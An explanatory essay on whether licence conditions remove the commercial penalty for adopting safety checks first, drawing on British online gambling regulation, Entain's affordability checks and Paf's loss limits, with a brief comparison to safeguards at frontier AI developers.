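# The cost of adding safeguards first, and whether licence conditions remove it: online gambling and frontier AI compared

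## What is the penalty for being first with a safeguard, and how could a licence remove it?

A first-mover penalty is the customers or revenue a company loses to rivals because it adds a safety measure before they do. It can arise wherever customers find the measure a nuisance and can easily buy a similar product elsewhere. Online gambling in Great Britain is a common example. John Carr, who campaigns for children's safety on the internet, describes operators there as holding back from checks until a rule bound them all. Developers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may face the same problem, because they also compete for customers and decide how much checking and refusing to build into their products.

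Safety friction is the delay, effort, refusal or limit that a safety measure imposes on a customer, such as having to upload a passport before placing a bet, or a cap on deposits. How much of it the customer feels depends on the design. In its policy paper *High stakes* (2023), the British government's Department for Culture, Media and Sport proposed detailed checks on the finances of gamblers who lost, for example, £1,000 within 24 hours. It said the checks should be "frictionless" for customers. Credit reference agencies would run them online, and operators would ask the customer for more information only as a last resort. The department expected the checks to affect about 3% of online accounts. Customers have little reason to leave over a check they never notice, so a company can sometimes reduce the penalty for being first through engineering alone.

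The first-mover penalty falls on a firm that is already in a market and adds a safeguard its competitors leave out. Despite the similar name, it is not the reverse of first-mover advantage, which concerns when a firm enters a market. Marvin Lieberman's encyclopedia entry *First mover advantage* defines that advantage as the benefit a firm gains from entering a new market early, for instance because its customers would find it costly to switch later. *First Movers Advantages* (Montgomery and Lieberman, 1988) lists four drawbacks of entering early: later entrants can free-ride on the pioneer's investments, they can wait until the technology and demand are clearer, a change in technology can give them a way in, and the pioneer may be slow to adapt. Early entry can still reduce the penalty, because a firm that entered early enough to lock in its customers should lose fewer of them when it adds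 a safeguard.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell subscriptions to chat assistants and coding tools, as well as metered access that other businesses build into their own products. The model usually runs on servers the developer controls, so the developer can add safeguards, which are measures that limit the system's harmful use or behaviour. The developer can train the model to refuse some requests, filter inputs and outputs, check users' ages, or reserve a risky capability for vetted customers. These measures also inconvenience honest customers. A filter meant to stop poisoners will sometimes block a chemistry teacher, and a security researcher may have to apply for access and wait. Some developers also publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's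 servers, and users can remove many of the safeguards from these models. Testing before release takes up the developer's time, but customers never see it. Formal models of AI competition mostly deal with this lost time.

### The hockey helmet problem

The economist Thomas Schelling (1973) gave an early account of the underlying problem in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. The paper begins with a *Newsweek* report on professional ice hockey players, written after one of them, Teddy Green, was hit on the head with a stick. Many players went without helmets out of vanity, fear of ridicule, or a belief that a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear them.

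According to a column in the Taipei Times (2005), a player without a helmet sees and hears a little better, which helps his team. Once his opponents take their helmets off too, the advantage cancels out and only the extra injuries remain. The column also says that players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote in secret, but it gives no figures.

Schelling turned the story into a general model, a many-person version of the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone chooses between the same two options, and one is better for each person whatever the others do. Yet each person does better when more of the others choose the other option, restraint. Schelling uses *k* for the size of the smallest group whose members gain by restraining themselves together while everybody else carries on as before. If *k* equals the whole population, an agreement benefits its members only if it binds everybody.

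He also distinguished two kinds of improvement. Some last without enforcement once people expect each other to comply, as when every driver keeps to the same side of the road. Others need coercion or an enforceable contract, because each participant would still gain by dropping out. A licence is essential only for the second kind.

Helmet wearing in hockey looks more like a habit that had become self-sustaining than a dilemma in which everyone defects as soon as they can, though the sport's later history does not settle the question. According to *Helmet holdouts* (Barry, 2019), about 30% of players in the National Hockey League went without a helmet in the 1978–79 season. The league did not require helmets until June 1979, and even then it let players who had already signed a professional contract opt out. So roughly seven players in ten had started wearing a helmet without a league rule.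 When the league lifted the rule for two seasons from 1992, few players took their helmets off. Greg Smyth of the Calgary Flames remembered playing ten games without his before putting it back on. For safeguards in general, this suggests that a period in which companies decline to act first is weak evidence that only a rule could have moved them.

Schelling also noticed that a rule can change how people feel about what it requires. He thought motorcyclists were probably happier to wear helmets in states that made them compulsory, because nobody there would take a helmet as a sign of fear. Similarly, a gambler who resents having to show a passport on one website may not mind if every website requires one.

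### Two firms and one check

Suppose two gambling firms have 100 customers each, and each customer is worth £10. An identity check would save a firm £50 in fraud and fines. If one firm adds the check alone, 15 of its customers, worth £150, move to the other. If both firms add it, customers can't avoid the check by switching between them, so each firm loses only 3, worth £30.

| Situation | Firm A earns | Firm B earns |
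|---|---|---|
| Neither firm checks | £1,000 | £1,000 |
| Only A checks | £900 | £1,150 |
| Only B checks | £1,150 | £900 |
| Both check | £1,020 | £1,020 |
| Both check, and an unlicensed seller takes 10 more customers from each | £920 | £920 |

If A checks alone, it keeps 85 customers, worth £850, and saves £50, for a total of £900. B then has 115 customers. If both check, each keeps 97 customers, worth £970, and saves £50, so each makes £1,020.

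If B has no check, adding one cuts A's earnings from £1,000 to £900. If B already has a check, A earns £1,020 by matching it and £1,150 by going without. A does better without the check in either case, and the same is true for B. Neither firm therefore adds one, and each earns £1,000, although each would earn £1,020 if both did. Schelling's *k* is two here, which is the whole population.

A promise between the firms to keep the check would not hold, because either could earn £130 more by dropping it while the other kept it. A licence condition, meaning a duty a company must meet to keep its legal permission to sell, can remove that incentive, but only if breaking it costs a firm more than it gains. In the example, the fine or the risk of losing the licence must cost a firm more than £130, after allowing for the chance that nobody notices the breach.

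The condition also applies only to the licensed market, which is the sellers and sales that the licence rules cover and that a regulator can enforce them against. If a third seller, with no licence and no check, takes 10 more customers from each firm, each firm keeps 87 customers. It then earns £870 plus the £50 saving, or £920, which is £80 less than before anyone checked. This movement of customers from licensed sellers to sellers outside the rules is called leakage.

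The check saves each firm £50 and a customer is worth £10, so a firm breaks even under the common rule if it loses five customers. A firm that loses *L* customers earns 10 × (100 − *L*) + 50, which equals the original £1,000 when *L* is 5. Three customers leave each firm anyway, so the firms would prefer no rule only if the unlicensed seller took more than two others from each.

A firm that expected to lose fewer than five customers by acting alone would make money on the check and could add it without a rule. The common rule therefore helps these firms only if each would lose more than five customers by adding the check alone, but fewer than five if they all added it. Whether a real safeguard meets both conditions is an empirical question.

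In the example, the operator loses customers in two ways. Some move to licensed rivals, which is the first-mover penalty in the strict sense. A common rule can prevent this because it removes the reason to switch. Others leave the licensed market altogether. A common rule cannot prevent that, and a stricter one may make it worse. Some of these customers give up gambling, which a regulator may not mind at all. The rest use unlicensed sellers, and to win them back the authorities have to reduce the friction or act against those sellers. *High stakes* rejected the black market as a reason to avoid tighter controls on licensed operators, but treated the threat as real. It proposed giving the regulator power to seek court orders requiring internet and payment companies to block illegal gambling sites.

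Earnings don't include the value of preventing harm to children or addicted gamblers, so a government might want the check even at £920 a firm. But leakage reduces that benefit too, because the customers who leak away face no check. Switching between licensed firms also reduces it when only one of them acts. The Department for Culture, Media and Sport pointed out that people suffering harm from gambling usually hold several accounts or can easily open new ones. A lone operator's safeguard may therefore protect them less than appears from its own records.

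### How a British gambling licence binds

The *Gambling Act 2005* makes common rules possible in Great Britain. Since 1 September 2007, it has been a crime under the Act's central offence to provide facilities for gambling without a licence or in breach of the licence's terms. There are a few exceptions, such as private gaming. The maximum penalty is 51 weeks in prison (six months in Scotland), a fine, or both. An operator that ignores a licence condition can therefore face prosecution as well as a dispute with its regulator.

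That regulator is the Gambling Commission, which the Act created to license gambling operators. The explanatory notes to the *Gambling Act 2005* (Department for Culture, Media and Sport, 2005) list three objectives that must guide it: keeping crime out of gambling, keeping gambling fair and open, and protecting children and other vulnerable people. The notes describe a licence requirement for online gambling operators based in Great Britain. An amendment that began to take effect in November 2014 extended the requirement to companies with no equipment in the country if they know, or should know, that people there use their service. A regulator may still struggle to enforce the rules against a company abroad.

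The way a licence condition is imposed affects the first-mover penalty. The Commission can set a general condition for every operator of a given class, after consulting on it and, unless the matter is urgent, giving three months' notice. Government ministers can do something similar through regulations. The Commission can also attach an individual condition to a single operator's licence. Any of these may require operators to identify their customers. A general condition puts competitors on the same footing, but an individual condition can leave the operator at the same disadvantage to its rivals as a voluntary check would.

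The Gambling Commission publishes its general conditions and codes together in *Licence Conditions and Codes of Practice* (2026). The current edition took effect on 29 July 2026. Its conditions require operators, among other things, to meet the Commission's technical standards and keep customers' money in separate bank accounts.

The codes contain two kinds of provision, of which social responsibility provisions are the binding kind. Section 82 of the Act, in the part on *Operating Licences* (2007), makes compliance with them a condition of every operating licence to which they are relevant. According to the Gambling Commission's *General* code section, an operator that breaches them risks prosecution, and the Commission may review its licence with a view to suspension, revocation or a financial penalty.

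Ordinary code provisions describe good practice. An operator may depart from one if it has considered the provision and can show that its own approach is reasonable in its circumstances or similarly effective. The Commission can count a departure against the operator in a licence review, but cannot impose a fine for it. Putting a safeguard only in an ordinary provision therefore removes only part of the penalty for being first, because rivals still have some room to do less.

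The Commission can also require all operators to adopt a measure that some have already adopted voluntarily. GAMSTOP, launched in 2018, lets people exclude themselves from online gambling sites with one request instead of asking each operator. Joining was at first voluntary for operators, according to the law firm Harris Hagan. On 14 January 2020 the Commission announced that participation would become a licence condition on 31 March, giving the remaining operators eleven weeks to join.

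## Did online gambling companies lose customers when they added checks alone?

In *Another Step Forward for Age Verification* (HuffPost UK, 2012), John Carr recalled that gambling sites in Britain used to ask new customers only to tick a box to confirm their age. He guessed that many companies feared that the first to put real obstacles in the way of signing up would lose customers to "less fastidious rivals". He gave no figures and named no company that had lost customers.

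Carr also mentioned weak enforcement as a possible reason in the same article. The penalties for letting children gamble were tiny, and enforcement fell mainly to overworked local officials who were unsure what powers they had over the internet. In that case, a company had little reason to check ages even if no customers would have left. Without the £50 saving in the two-firm example above, each firm would lose £30 when both checked, and neither would want a common rule. Fear of rivals and weak enforcement both lead to a market without checks, so we can't tell from the lack of checks which one caused it.

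Carr advised the children's charity NCH on the internet at the time he was describing. In 2004 NCH, GamCare and CitizenCard had a 16-year-old girl try to register on 37 gambling sites. She lied about her age and paid with a Solo debit card, which one bank issued to children as young as 11. She was able to register on 30 of the sites, the law firm Pinsent Masons reported. According to The Register's *11 year-old-kids free to gamble online*, she could then use the same account to bet by telephone and interactive television.

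The other seven sites, including Ladbrokes and the National Lottery, stopped her, so some companies had working checks before British gambling licences required age verification. The available systems searched official and financial records during registration and accepted or refused the customer at once. Most adults would barely have noticed. The checks would mainly have inconvenienced adults with few entries in those records, such as people who had just moved.

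Some of the seven may not have added checks voluntarily. Alderney and the Isle of Man already required age checks, and NCH found that every operator based there used them. The National Lottery had a single licensed operator, so a customer who disliked its check couldn't buy the same ticket elsewhere. Ladbrokes had many rivals, so it is the more useful example if neither island licensed its site.

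Neither Pinsent Masons nor The Register reported whether these seven companies lost customers because of the checks. The test counted the sites that let a child in, so it wasn't designed to measure lost customers. Measuring the penalty for adding checks first would have required comparing how many adults gave up partway through registration on sites with and without a check.

### What Entain lost

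Ladbrokes now belongs to Entain, a London-listed group that also owns Coral and Foxy Bingo. Entain provides the most direct evidence of a gambling company losing customers to competitors because of its controls, although these were affordability checks, which are meant to establish whether customers can afford their losses. Entain could ask customers for payslips or bank statements as part of these checks.

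The checks cost Entain about 10% of its UK online revenue in 2022, or nearly £100m, according to company executives in Racing Post's *Affordability checks hit Entain revenues by £100 million as annual results released* (2023). Its number of active UK customers rose by 13% that year. Even if revenue had stayed level, that would mean about 12% less revenue per customer, and revenue fell in the second half of the year. Entain was gaining customers who spent little and losing revenue from those who spent a lot. Its interim chief executive, Stella David, later described a decline in "higher value customers" that the company had since begun to reverse.

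The 10% figure is Entain's estimate of how much less it earned because of the checks. The finance chief, Rob Wood, said the British online market would ordinarily have grown by a mid to high single-digit percentage. But 2022 was unusual because trade in betting shops was recovering from the pandemic. Entain's revenue from its shops rose by 66%, and some online gamblers may have gone back to them.

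Wood also had a reason to make the number sound large. The government was about to publish its plans for financial checks in *High stakes*, and he told the newspaper it was important to point out to Westminster the damage. He called it "ludicrous" to think that those customers had stopped betting, but he didn't say how many had gone to licensed competitors, gone to unlicensed sites, or cut down.

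Two years later he was more specific. He said in The Independent's *Ladbrokes owner Entain strengthens earnings as it bets on online growth* (2025) that Entain had applied tighter controls to customers' play, and "as a result we were losing customers to things like competition". By then the government's plans were public, and he was explaining to investors a slump that had ended. He still had some reason to blame the controls, because the alternative was to blame the company's products or its management. But a finance chief also usually has reason not to tell shareholders that rivals took the company's customers.

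The company's accounts partly support him. Entain's *FY24 marked the Group's return to organic growth* (2025) describes the company's online business in the UK and Ireland as growing "back in line with the market" in the last quarter of 2024. It must therefore have been growing more slowly than the market before then, and so losing share to competitors. Entain attributed the weak first half of that year to its "previous approach to regulatory implementation".

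Entain may have lost some of that share for other reasons. In Entain's *Q4 2024 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Wood said that customers in markets such as the UK had just seen meaningful product improvements "for the first time in a long time". David compared the business in 2022 and 2023 to a leaky bucket, because it kept too few of the customers it paid to attract. A gambler who left Ladbrokes in 2023 could have left because of a request for bank statements or because the app was slow.

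### Whether Entain acted alone

Entain's chief executive in 2023, Jette Nygaard-Andersen, called the affordability checks "regulator-enforced". The Gambling Commission denied that it had required them ahead of the government's review. Entain had reason to be cautious, because in 2022 it had reached a settlement with the Commission over failures in social responsibility and money-laundering controls. It is therefore a poor example of a company volunteering for a stricter standard out of conviction.

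The size of the commercial penalty, though, depends less on the company's motive than on what its rivals were doing. If the Commission had pushed every operator equally hard, a customer who left Entain would have been asked for payslips at the next site too. That doesn't seem to have happened. When the industry agreed a common code in 2024, the Commission's chief executive, Andrew Rhodes, said it would help with operators' "varying approaches", and the minister responsible, Lucy Frazer, called the existing approach inconsistent. Entain therefore seems to have been under pressure from its regulator and stricter than at least some of its competitors.

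So the Entain case can count as evidence on the cost of adding safeguards first, even if the company had little choice. It is poor evidence on whether companies refuse to act until somebody makes them.

### The 2024 code and the recovery

The Betting and Gaming Council, the industry's trade body, announced the voluntary code in May 2024. It had drawn up the code with the Gambling Commission as a stopgap until the "frictionless" checks promised in *High stakes* were ready. The thresholds use net deposits, which are what a customer pays in minus what they take out.

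| Net deposits | What the operator must do | Financial documents |
|---|---|---|
| Below the upper thresholds, but high enough to trigger a basic vulnerability check | At least one lighter step, such as a questionnaire, a phone call or a request to set a deposit limit | Not required |
| Over £5,000 in a rolling month (£2,500 for customers aged 18–24) | A risk assessment for signs of harm, which may include an estimate of income or wealth | Not required |
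| Over £25,000 in a rolling 12 months | A thorough check | Often required |

Entain's online revenue in the UK and Ireland was 8% lower in the first half of 2024 than a year earlier, but 14% higher in the second half. The company called the code a turning point in reducing friction for customers, according to Racing Post's *Ladbrokes and Coral owner Entain cites good progress in 'must-win markets'* (2025). At first glance, this resembles the two-firm example, in which a common standard removes customers' reason to switch.

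But the code loosened the checks as well as making them more alike. The Betting and Gaming Council promoted it as a way to spare many customers from handing over private documents. A heavy gambler might have returned to Ladbrokes because its competitors had become as strict as it was, or because Ladbrokes had stopped asking for bank statements. Only the first explanation would show that a common rule removes the first-mover penalty, since the second would show only that customers dislike being asked for documents. Telling them apart would require a code that made every operator as strict as Entain, Ladbrokes' owner, had been.

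The code was also voluntary. If it did help Entain, it did so without any threat to a licence, although the regulator had helped to write it. It is therefore weak support for the view that only a licence condition can make competitors adopt the same checks. An agreement that relaxes the checks of its strictest members is also easier to reach than one that requires every member to do more.

Much of the recovery had little to do with the code. Wood told investors that growth had returned mainly because a full year had passed since the regulatory changes of 2023. Suppose stricter checks cut a company's monthly revenue from £100 to £90, and it stays there. Comparisons with the year before would show a 10% fall for twelve months and then no fall, even though none of the lost customers had come back.

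That effect alone can bring growth back to zero, but not up to 14%. Entain was also growing from a weak base. If the two halves of 2023 had equal revenue, a fall of 8% and a rise of 14% would average 3% growth for the year. Entain reported 2%, which suggests that revenue was lower in the second half of 2023, though the figures are rounded and the difference could be small.

Entain was also lucky. In the last quarter of 2024, its online sports revenue in the UK and Ireland rose by 45%, while the amount customers staked on sport rose by only 5%. The difference came mostly from sporting results that favoured the bookmaker. Online gaming revenue, which doesn't depend on sporting results, rose by 13%. Entain also credited faster sites, a new betting tool, a loyalty scheme and a reorganised management team. Wood said the code had "helped", and the figures probably don't support a stronger claim.

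### Paf and its annual loss limit

Paf is a much clearer case than Entain of a company acting first. It is owned by the government of Åland, an autonomous group of Finnish islands with about 30,000 inhabitants. In September 2018 it began capping each customer's losses on its online games at €30,000 a year, and it has lowered the limit repeatedly since then. In *Paf upkeeps social funding despite highest compliance scrutiny* (2025), the trade outlet SBC News described Paf as the only European operator to impose a general annual loss limit on itself.

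Paf (2019) reported that its first limit and other measures against problem gambling had reduced revenue from its biggest players by €4m a year. It also forecast the cost of later cuts to the limit when it announced them (SBC News, 2019; Paf, 2020; Paf, 2023).

| Date | General annual loss limit | Paf's figure for lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
| September 2018, phased in over a year | €30,000 | €4m a year |
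| October 2019 (announced) | €25,000 | About €2m |
| January 2021 | €20,000 | €2m–3m |
| April 2023 (announced) | €17,500, and less for the youngest customers | About €7m a year |
| March 2025 | €16,000 | – |
| February 2026 | €15,000 | – |

The four figures add up to €15m or €16m. Paf's revenue in 2022 was €165.7m, so the limits appear to have cost it a little under a tenth of its revenue. The comparison is rough because Paf made each estimate against a different year's revenue.

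In 2018, with the limit partly in place, Paf's online revenue fell to €80.0m from €84.5m the year before, and the group's operating profit fell by 16%, according to SoloAzar's *Fewer high rollers leads to a lower result for Paf* (2019). The chief executive, Christer Fahlstedt, attributed the fall in profit entirely to lower earnings from big players. The number of active players grew by 24%, so Paf, like Entain, had more customers but earned less from its heaviest spenders. Gaming Intelligence reported that players who lost more than €30,000 still brought in €9.6m in 2018, which is about 12% of that year's online revenue.

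Paf's revenue rose by 12% in 2025 to a record €214.5m, and its profit reached €57.2m, according to SBC News' *Paf passes €200m revenue mark in 2025* (2026). Revenue from customers who lost less than €8,000 in the year grew by 17.5%. Paf had no customers left in what it calls its "red" segment, those with annual losses above €30,000.

Paf's record shows that a gambling company can cap its customers' losses and still do well. But Paf might have earned more without the cap, and some of its growth came from buying other companies. In 2020, its online revenue rose by 18.8% to €100.4m, but Focus Gaming News' *Paf reports drop in revenue after lowering loss limits* (2021) attributed €18.4m of the total to an acquisition. Without it, online revenue would have been €82.0m, about 3% less than the year before. Revenue per online customer fell by 17%. Paf blamed both its limits and the restrictions that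 several countries had placed on gambling during the pandemic. Two years later, revenue from its higher-loss customers increased. In SBC News' *Paf reports strong 2022 profits and investments in responsible gaming* (2023), Fahlstedt attributed this mostly to the purchase of the Swedish Speedy brands.

Few other companies have an owner like Paf's. The Åland government chooses its chair, board and auditors (Government of Åland, *Protokoll fört vid enskild föredragning*, 2025). The government took €21.5m of the 2024 profit for the islands (Government of Åland, *Protokoll fört vid pleniföredragning*, 2025). An owner that also has to care for people with gambling problems can accept a lower profit more readily than a pension fund, but losing a few million euros still matters to a community of 30,000 people.

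Paf's position in the market is just as odd. It has a monopoly on Åland and holds licences in countries such as Sweden and Spain, yet about two-thirds of its turnover in 2021 came from mainland Finland, where it had no licence (Nikkinen, Pihkala and Marionneau, 2023, *Between offshore competition and a duopoly*). Its only authorised competitor in that market, its largest, was the state monopoly, Veikkaus, which also had compulsory loss limits. According to iGaming Capital, Veikkaus's revenue fell by 12.7% in 2021, largely because of those limits and compulsory identification on slot machines. Ladbrokes would face very different competition if it introduced a loss limit like Paf's in Britain.

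Paf's Fahlstedt said in Focus Gaming News' *Paf wants to reduce its annual player loss limits even further* that customers can quite easily carry on with another operator, so Finland needs common deposit limits. Paf wants to reach an annual loss limit of €8,000, but he said it had to move at a pace that a company in a competitive market could sustain. Paf has some self-interest in this. It has applied for a licence in mainland Finland, where the market is due to open to competition in July 2027, and a national limit would cost it less than it would cost rivals that still rely on customers who lose large sums. But its behaviour fits what he said, because it has taken more than seven years to halve its limit when it could have done so in a day.

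### Money lost to rivals and money given up

Most of the revenue Paf gave up wasn't a first-mover penalty in the strict sense. A gambling site with 1,000 customers might have ten who lose €10,000 a year each and 990 who lose €100 each, giving it revenue of €199,000. If it caps annual losses at €5,000 and the ten big losers stay and stop at the cap, the site gives up €50,000, a quarter of its revenue, without losing any customers. If all ten leave for a site without a cap, the first site loses €100,000.

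A common rule could restore only part of this lost revenue. With the same cap everywhere, the ten customers would have no reason to leave, and the site would get back the €5,000 that each of them could still lose there. It would still forgo the other €50,000, because the cap is meant to stop customers from losing that money. Some capped customers will take their remaining money to another site, as Fahlstedt pointed out. A national limit on total losses across all operators would prevent that, but it wouldn't bring the money back to the first site.

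Paf could lose much less revenue from its latest cut to customers' loss limit than it suggests. The cut lowers the limit from €17,500 in 2024 to €15,000. Paf presents this as the end of revenue from customers who lost between €15,000 and €30,000, a group that brought in €18.3m in 2024. But if those customers stay and lose €15,000 each, Paf gives up at most a seventh of that revenue, or about €2.6m. It would lose the rest only if they left.

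Entain's figure of nearly £100m combines two kinds of loss. Some customers presumably failed an affordability check and had to spend less, which would also have happened if every company had been required to run the same checks. Others refused to send their payslips and opened an account with a competitor. Entain didn't publish how much it lost in each way. If its estimate is right, Entain lost at most 10% of its UK online revenue in 2022 by being stricter than its rivals, and probably less.

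Unlike either of these controls, a one-off age check at registration applies to every new customer, including the great majority who will never lose much. If a check puts off one in twenty customers regardless of how much they spend, the imaginary site above loses about €10,000 of its €199,000. Most of that could go to rivals, because a new customer has no money in the account yet and can register elsewhere in a few minutes. However, an automatic search of public records is far less demanding for customers than having to provide bank statements. The company also loses its under-age customers, which is the purpose of the check.

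The losses would also be harder to see. Entain could watch high-value customers disappear from its accounts, but people who give up during registration never appear in them. Entain's and Paf's experience therefore doesn't show how many customers a bookmaker would have lost in 2004 by checking ages on its own. It does make Carr's guess more believable, since it shows that gamblers react to friction and that competitors benefit. Ladbrokes checked ages when most sites didn't, and it was still one of Britain's main bookmaking brands twenty years later. The check evidently didn't ruin it, but a much smaller loss could still have been enough to deter the other 30 sites.

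## What changed when the checks became licence conditions?

In 2004, most of the sites in NCH's test let a 16-year-old girl register. Letting children gamble was already illegal, but no British licence yet required operators to verify a customer's age, which means checking it against records or documents rather than asking the customer to tick a box. That requirement took effect on 1 September 2007 with the *Gambling Act 2005*.

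For almost twelve years, the duty to verify age allowed a delay. According to the Gambling Commission's *Changes to the licence conditions and codes of practice* (2019), an operator had 72 hours to verify a new customer's age, and the customer could deposit money and bet in the meantime. Operators also still had to make customers affirm that they were old enough, so the tick box remained.

The 72 hours mattered most for adults whom an automatic search couldn't find. British operators usually paid a company such as Experian to search the electoral roll, driving licence records and credit files. *Effective age verification techniques*, a 2012–13 Oxford Internet Institute study by Nash, O'Connell and colleagues, reported an industry estimate that these searches could confirm up to 85% of British adults. Experian said that up to 90% of the bookmaker Betfred's customers passed first time. So perhaps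 100 to 150 of every 1,000 adults who registered had to send in documents or wait for a manual check. The allowance let them bet straight away, so the original duty gave adults very little reason to go to another site. It also let a child who lied gamble for up to three days.

### The end of the 72 hours

The Commission abolished the allowance on 7 May 2019. Since then, operators have had to verify a customer's age before the customer can deposit money, gamble or play the free versions of gambling games. For the first time, adults whom the databases missed had to wait for verification before they could gamble.

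Most operators that responded to the Gambling Commission's consultation supported the change, but many would have preferred a shorter allowance, such as 24 hours. Several objected to checking the many people who register but never deposit. One respondent pointed out that a new customer might miss the chance to bet on an event that was about to start. The Commission rejected allowances of 24 or 48 hours because it thought only a check before the first deposit would reduce the risk to children.

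Operators' estimates of the cost of new systems and training ranged from tens of thousands of pounds to hundreds of thousands. Some also forecast millions in lost revenue because the checks would put off new customers. These estimates may be too high. Some operators had costed a stricter system than the Commission proposed, with a check at registration rather than before the first deposit. Operators also had a reason to estimate high while the Commission was still deciding.

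The rule would bind every licensed operator at once, so even if the forecasts were right, they didn't describe a first-mover penalty. The operators may not have allowed for this when they answered. If they did, they were predicting that people would give up gambling online or go to unlicensed sites.

Some operators told the Commission that their systems already complied. They were verifying customers before the first deposit while their competitors could wait three days, so not every operator had waited for a rule before adding the check. The Commission didn't say how many operators reported this, or whether they had been losing sign-ups.

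Customers who responded to the consultation worried less about delays in signing up than about operators withholding their winnings. An operator that verifies customers late may ask for documents when they try to withdraw money, so an earlier check brings forward some of that inconvenience rather than adding to it. However, these respondents are probably more patient than people who abandon a registration form, and the number of sign-ups an operator loses depends on the second group.

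Operators also cared about who else had to comply. Betting and gaming companies wanted the same rule for subscription lotteries and lotteries with infrequent draws, which the Commission had left out because it considered them less risky. Some asked it to treat casino-style games on social platforms similarly. Companies might ask for this because they fear losing customers to less restricted products, or just because they want to burden their competitors.

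### What operators told the Oxford researchers

The Oxford study is the best source on how licensed operators saw the duty while the 72-hour allowance was still in place. Nash and colleagues conducted 38 interviews and analysed 37, because one recording failed. The interviewees included staff from 12 gambling companies and four national regulators, as well as people from online retail, social gaming, identity companies and children's charities. The gambling part covered Britain, Denmark, Italy and Spain.

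They concluded that regular audits put an "equal (and predictable) burden on all licensed operators". Reliable checks are expensive to set up and run, so an operator has more reason to pay for them if doing so protects its licence and it can be sure that its licensed competitors are paying too. An audit also makes it much harder for an operator to drop its check quietly while its rivals keep theirs. Operators had to report every false claim about age, and the annual audit took these reports into account.

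This is the researchers' interpretation. They quote no operator that had put off checks for fear of its rivals, and they published no figures on lost customers or market shares. Bwin.Party, an online gambling company, paid for the study. Evidence that licensing works strengthens licensed companies' case for action against unlicensed competitors, which were among the interviewees' biggest complaints. The researchers found interviewees through their existing contacts and then through recommendations, so they may have missed operators that resented the system or did only the minimum.

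Their evidence that the checks kept children out is somewhat better. One regulator received fewer than 20 reports of under-age gambling a year. Some of these involved adults who had lost money and pretended to be children, because operators had to return a child's deposits. An interviewee from a children's charity had heard of no case since September 2007 in which a child had gambled just by ticking a box. A child who used a parent's name and card could still have passed the search without anyone reporting it.

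The checks had also become less of a nuisance. In Denmark, Italy and Spain, operators could compare a customer's details with official records, often within a fraction of a second. Operators and regulators preferred this to every other method. Because these states both required the check and made it easy, an operator with the same access might have lost few customers even if it had been the only one checking. France, by contrast, required people to submit copies of identity documents. Several interviewees said their companies had decided against applying for a French licence because of its conditions. A licence condition puts the same burden only on companies that choose to take out the licence.

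### The same age limit without the audits

Online alcohol sales in Britain also had an age limit of 18, but the authorities rarely enforced it. Officials warned retailers that a tick box was unlikely to be good enough, but said there was "no definitive answer" about which precautions would be.

Many sellers did little to check buyers' ages. Nash and colleagues found that sellers commonly combined a tick box with payment by credit card, although holding a credit card doesn't prove a person's age. Some retailers relied on delivery drivers to ask for identification, but the researchers doubted that busy drivers would often start an argument at the door.

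They also said that responsible sellers of age-rated films and video games faced unfair competition from companies that wouldn't pay for checks. John Carr gave the same explanation for the gambling sites of the early 2000s, but the law already required film and game sellers to check ages. If the explanation is right for these sellers too, a legal duty doesn't remove the first-mover penalty when companies can safely ignore it.

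But alcohol and gambling differ in more than enforcement. Alcohol retailers had low profit margins and often sold to a customer only once, whereas a gambling account can bring in money for years. Only one company, a wine seller, searched databases much as a gambling operator would, and it sold regular cases to repeat customers, so it could spread the cost of the search over many orders. Unlike supermarkets selling alcohol, gambling operators also had to identify their customers to prevent money laundering, so checking their ages added little cost.

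Alcohol sellers also had licences to lose, so the lack of a licence doesn't explain the difference. One retailer in the study sent out its online orders from local shops, whose managers held licences from the local authority and risked losing them if an under-age sale was discovered. It also sold bottles only in multiples, which it thought would put off teenagers looking for something cheap. The threat to a licence seems to have influenced how this retailer organised its business, but inspections across the trade were too rare for the threat to have much effect.

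NCH's 2004 test allows a closer comparison, because all the sites sold gambling and could buy the same checking technology. Alderney and the Isle of Man made age checks compulsory, and all the operators based there had them, while most of the others let the girl in. But only seven of the 37 sites stopped her, so at most seven were based on the islands. Companies that already intended to check ages may also have been more willing to set up there.

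Britain's 2007 reform brought in a specific duty, a specialist regulator and a licence that depended on compliance, all on the same day. The age limit alone can't explain the change, because it already existed. The alcohol trade suggests that adding a licence achieves little unless somebody inspects. Enforcement therefore probably did more than the wording of the rule, although a clear rule makes enforcement easier, because it's hard to punish a shop for not taking precautions that nobody has defined.

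All this helps explain why gambling companies checked ages, but it doesn't show that they stopped losing customers by checking. Showing that would require figures on what happened to each company when a rule took effect.

### Two new conditions during a lockdown

Until 31 March 2020, operators could choose whether to join GAMSTOP, the self-exclusion scheme. Those that joined had to turn away everyone who had signed up to it, while those that didn't could still take these gamblers' bets. Some of these gamblers must have been valuable customers, since people usually exclude themselves because they gamble too much. The incentive to stay out also grew as more operators joined, because excluded gamblers had fewer other places to bet.

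Compulsory membership removed the advantage that licensed operators had gained by not joining. It didn't restore the revenue that early members had given up, because now no licensed operator could accept excluded gamblers.

The first national lockdown makes it hard to tell whether operators had profited by staying out of GAMSTOP. If they had, those that joined in the last eleven weeks before the deadline should have lost market share to those that joined early, once both had to turn the same people away. But the lockdown became law on 26 March 2020, five days before membership became compulsory. It closed betting shops, and most live sport had already stopped. A bookmaker that relied on football would have lost market share to an online casino that spring, whenever each had joined.

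The credit card ban followed on 14 April. Until then each operator could decide whether to accept credit cards, although customers already made the vast majority of online deposits with debit cards. From that date no licensed operator could accept a credit card for online gambling, either directly or through a digital wallet. A few exceptions remained, such as lottery tickets bought with groceries.

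Compliance appears to have been good. The Gambling Commission's *Prohibition of gambling on credit cards* (2021) cites a major high street bank, which reported that credit card payments to gambling businesses had fallen to a very low level. The Commission found no systemic breaches by operators, and the main wallet providers promised to block gambling with money from a credit card. A few payments got through at first because some gambling companies had used the wrong merchant codes. Banks can see these payments, so the Commission didn't have to rely on operators' own reports.

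The Commission also surveyed 131 people who had gambled with a credit card before the ban. Because of the ban, 49% now gambled with money they had available, and 15% used another form of borrowing. None said that the ban had made them stop gambling. Operators therefore seem to have kept most of these customers, though the customers may have had less to spend. The sample is small, and the Commission didn't ask whether people had moved from one licensed operator to another.

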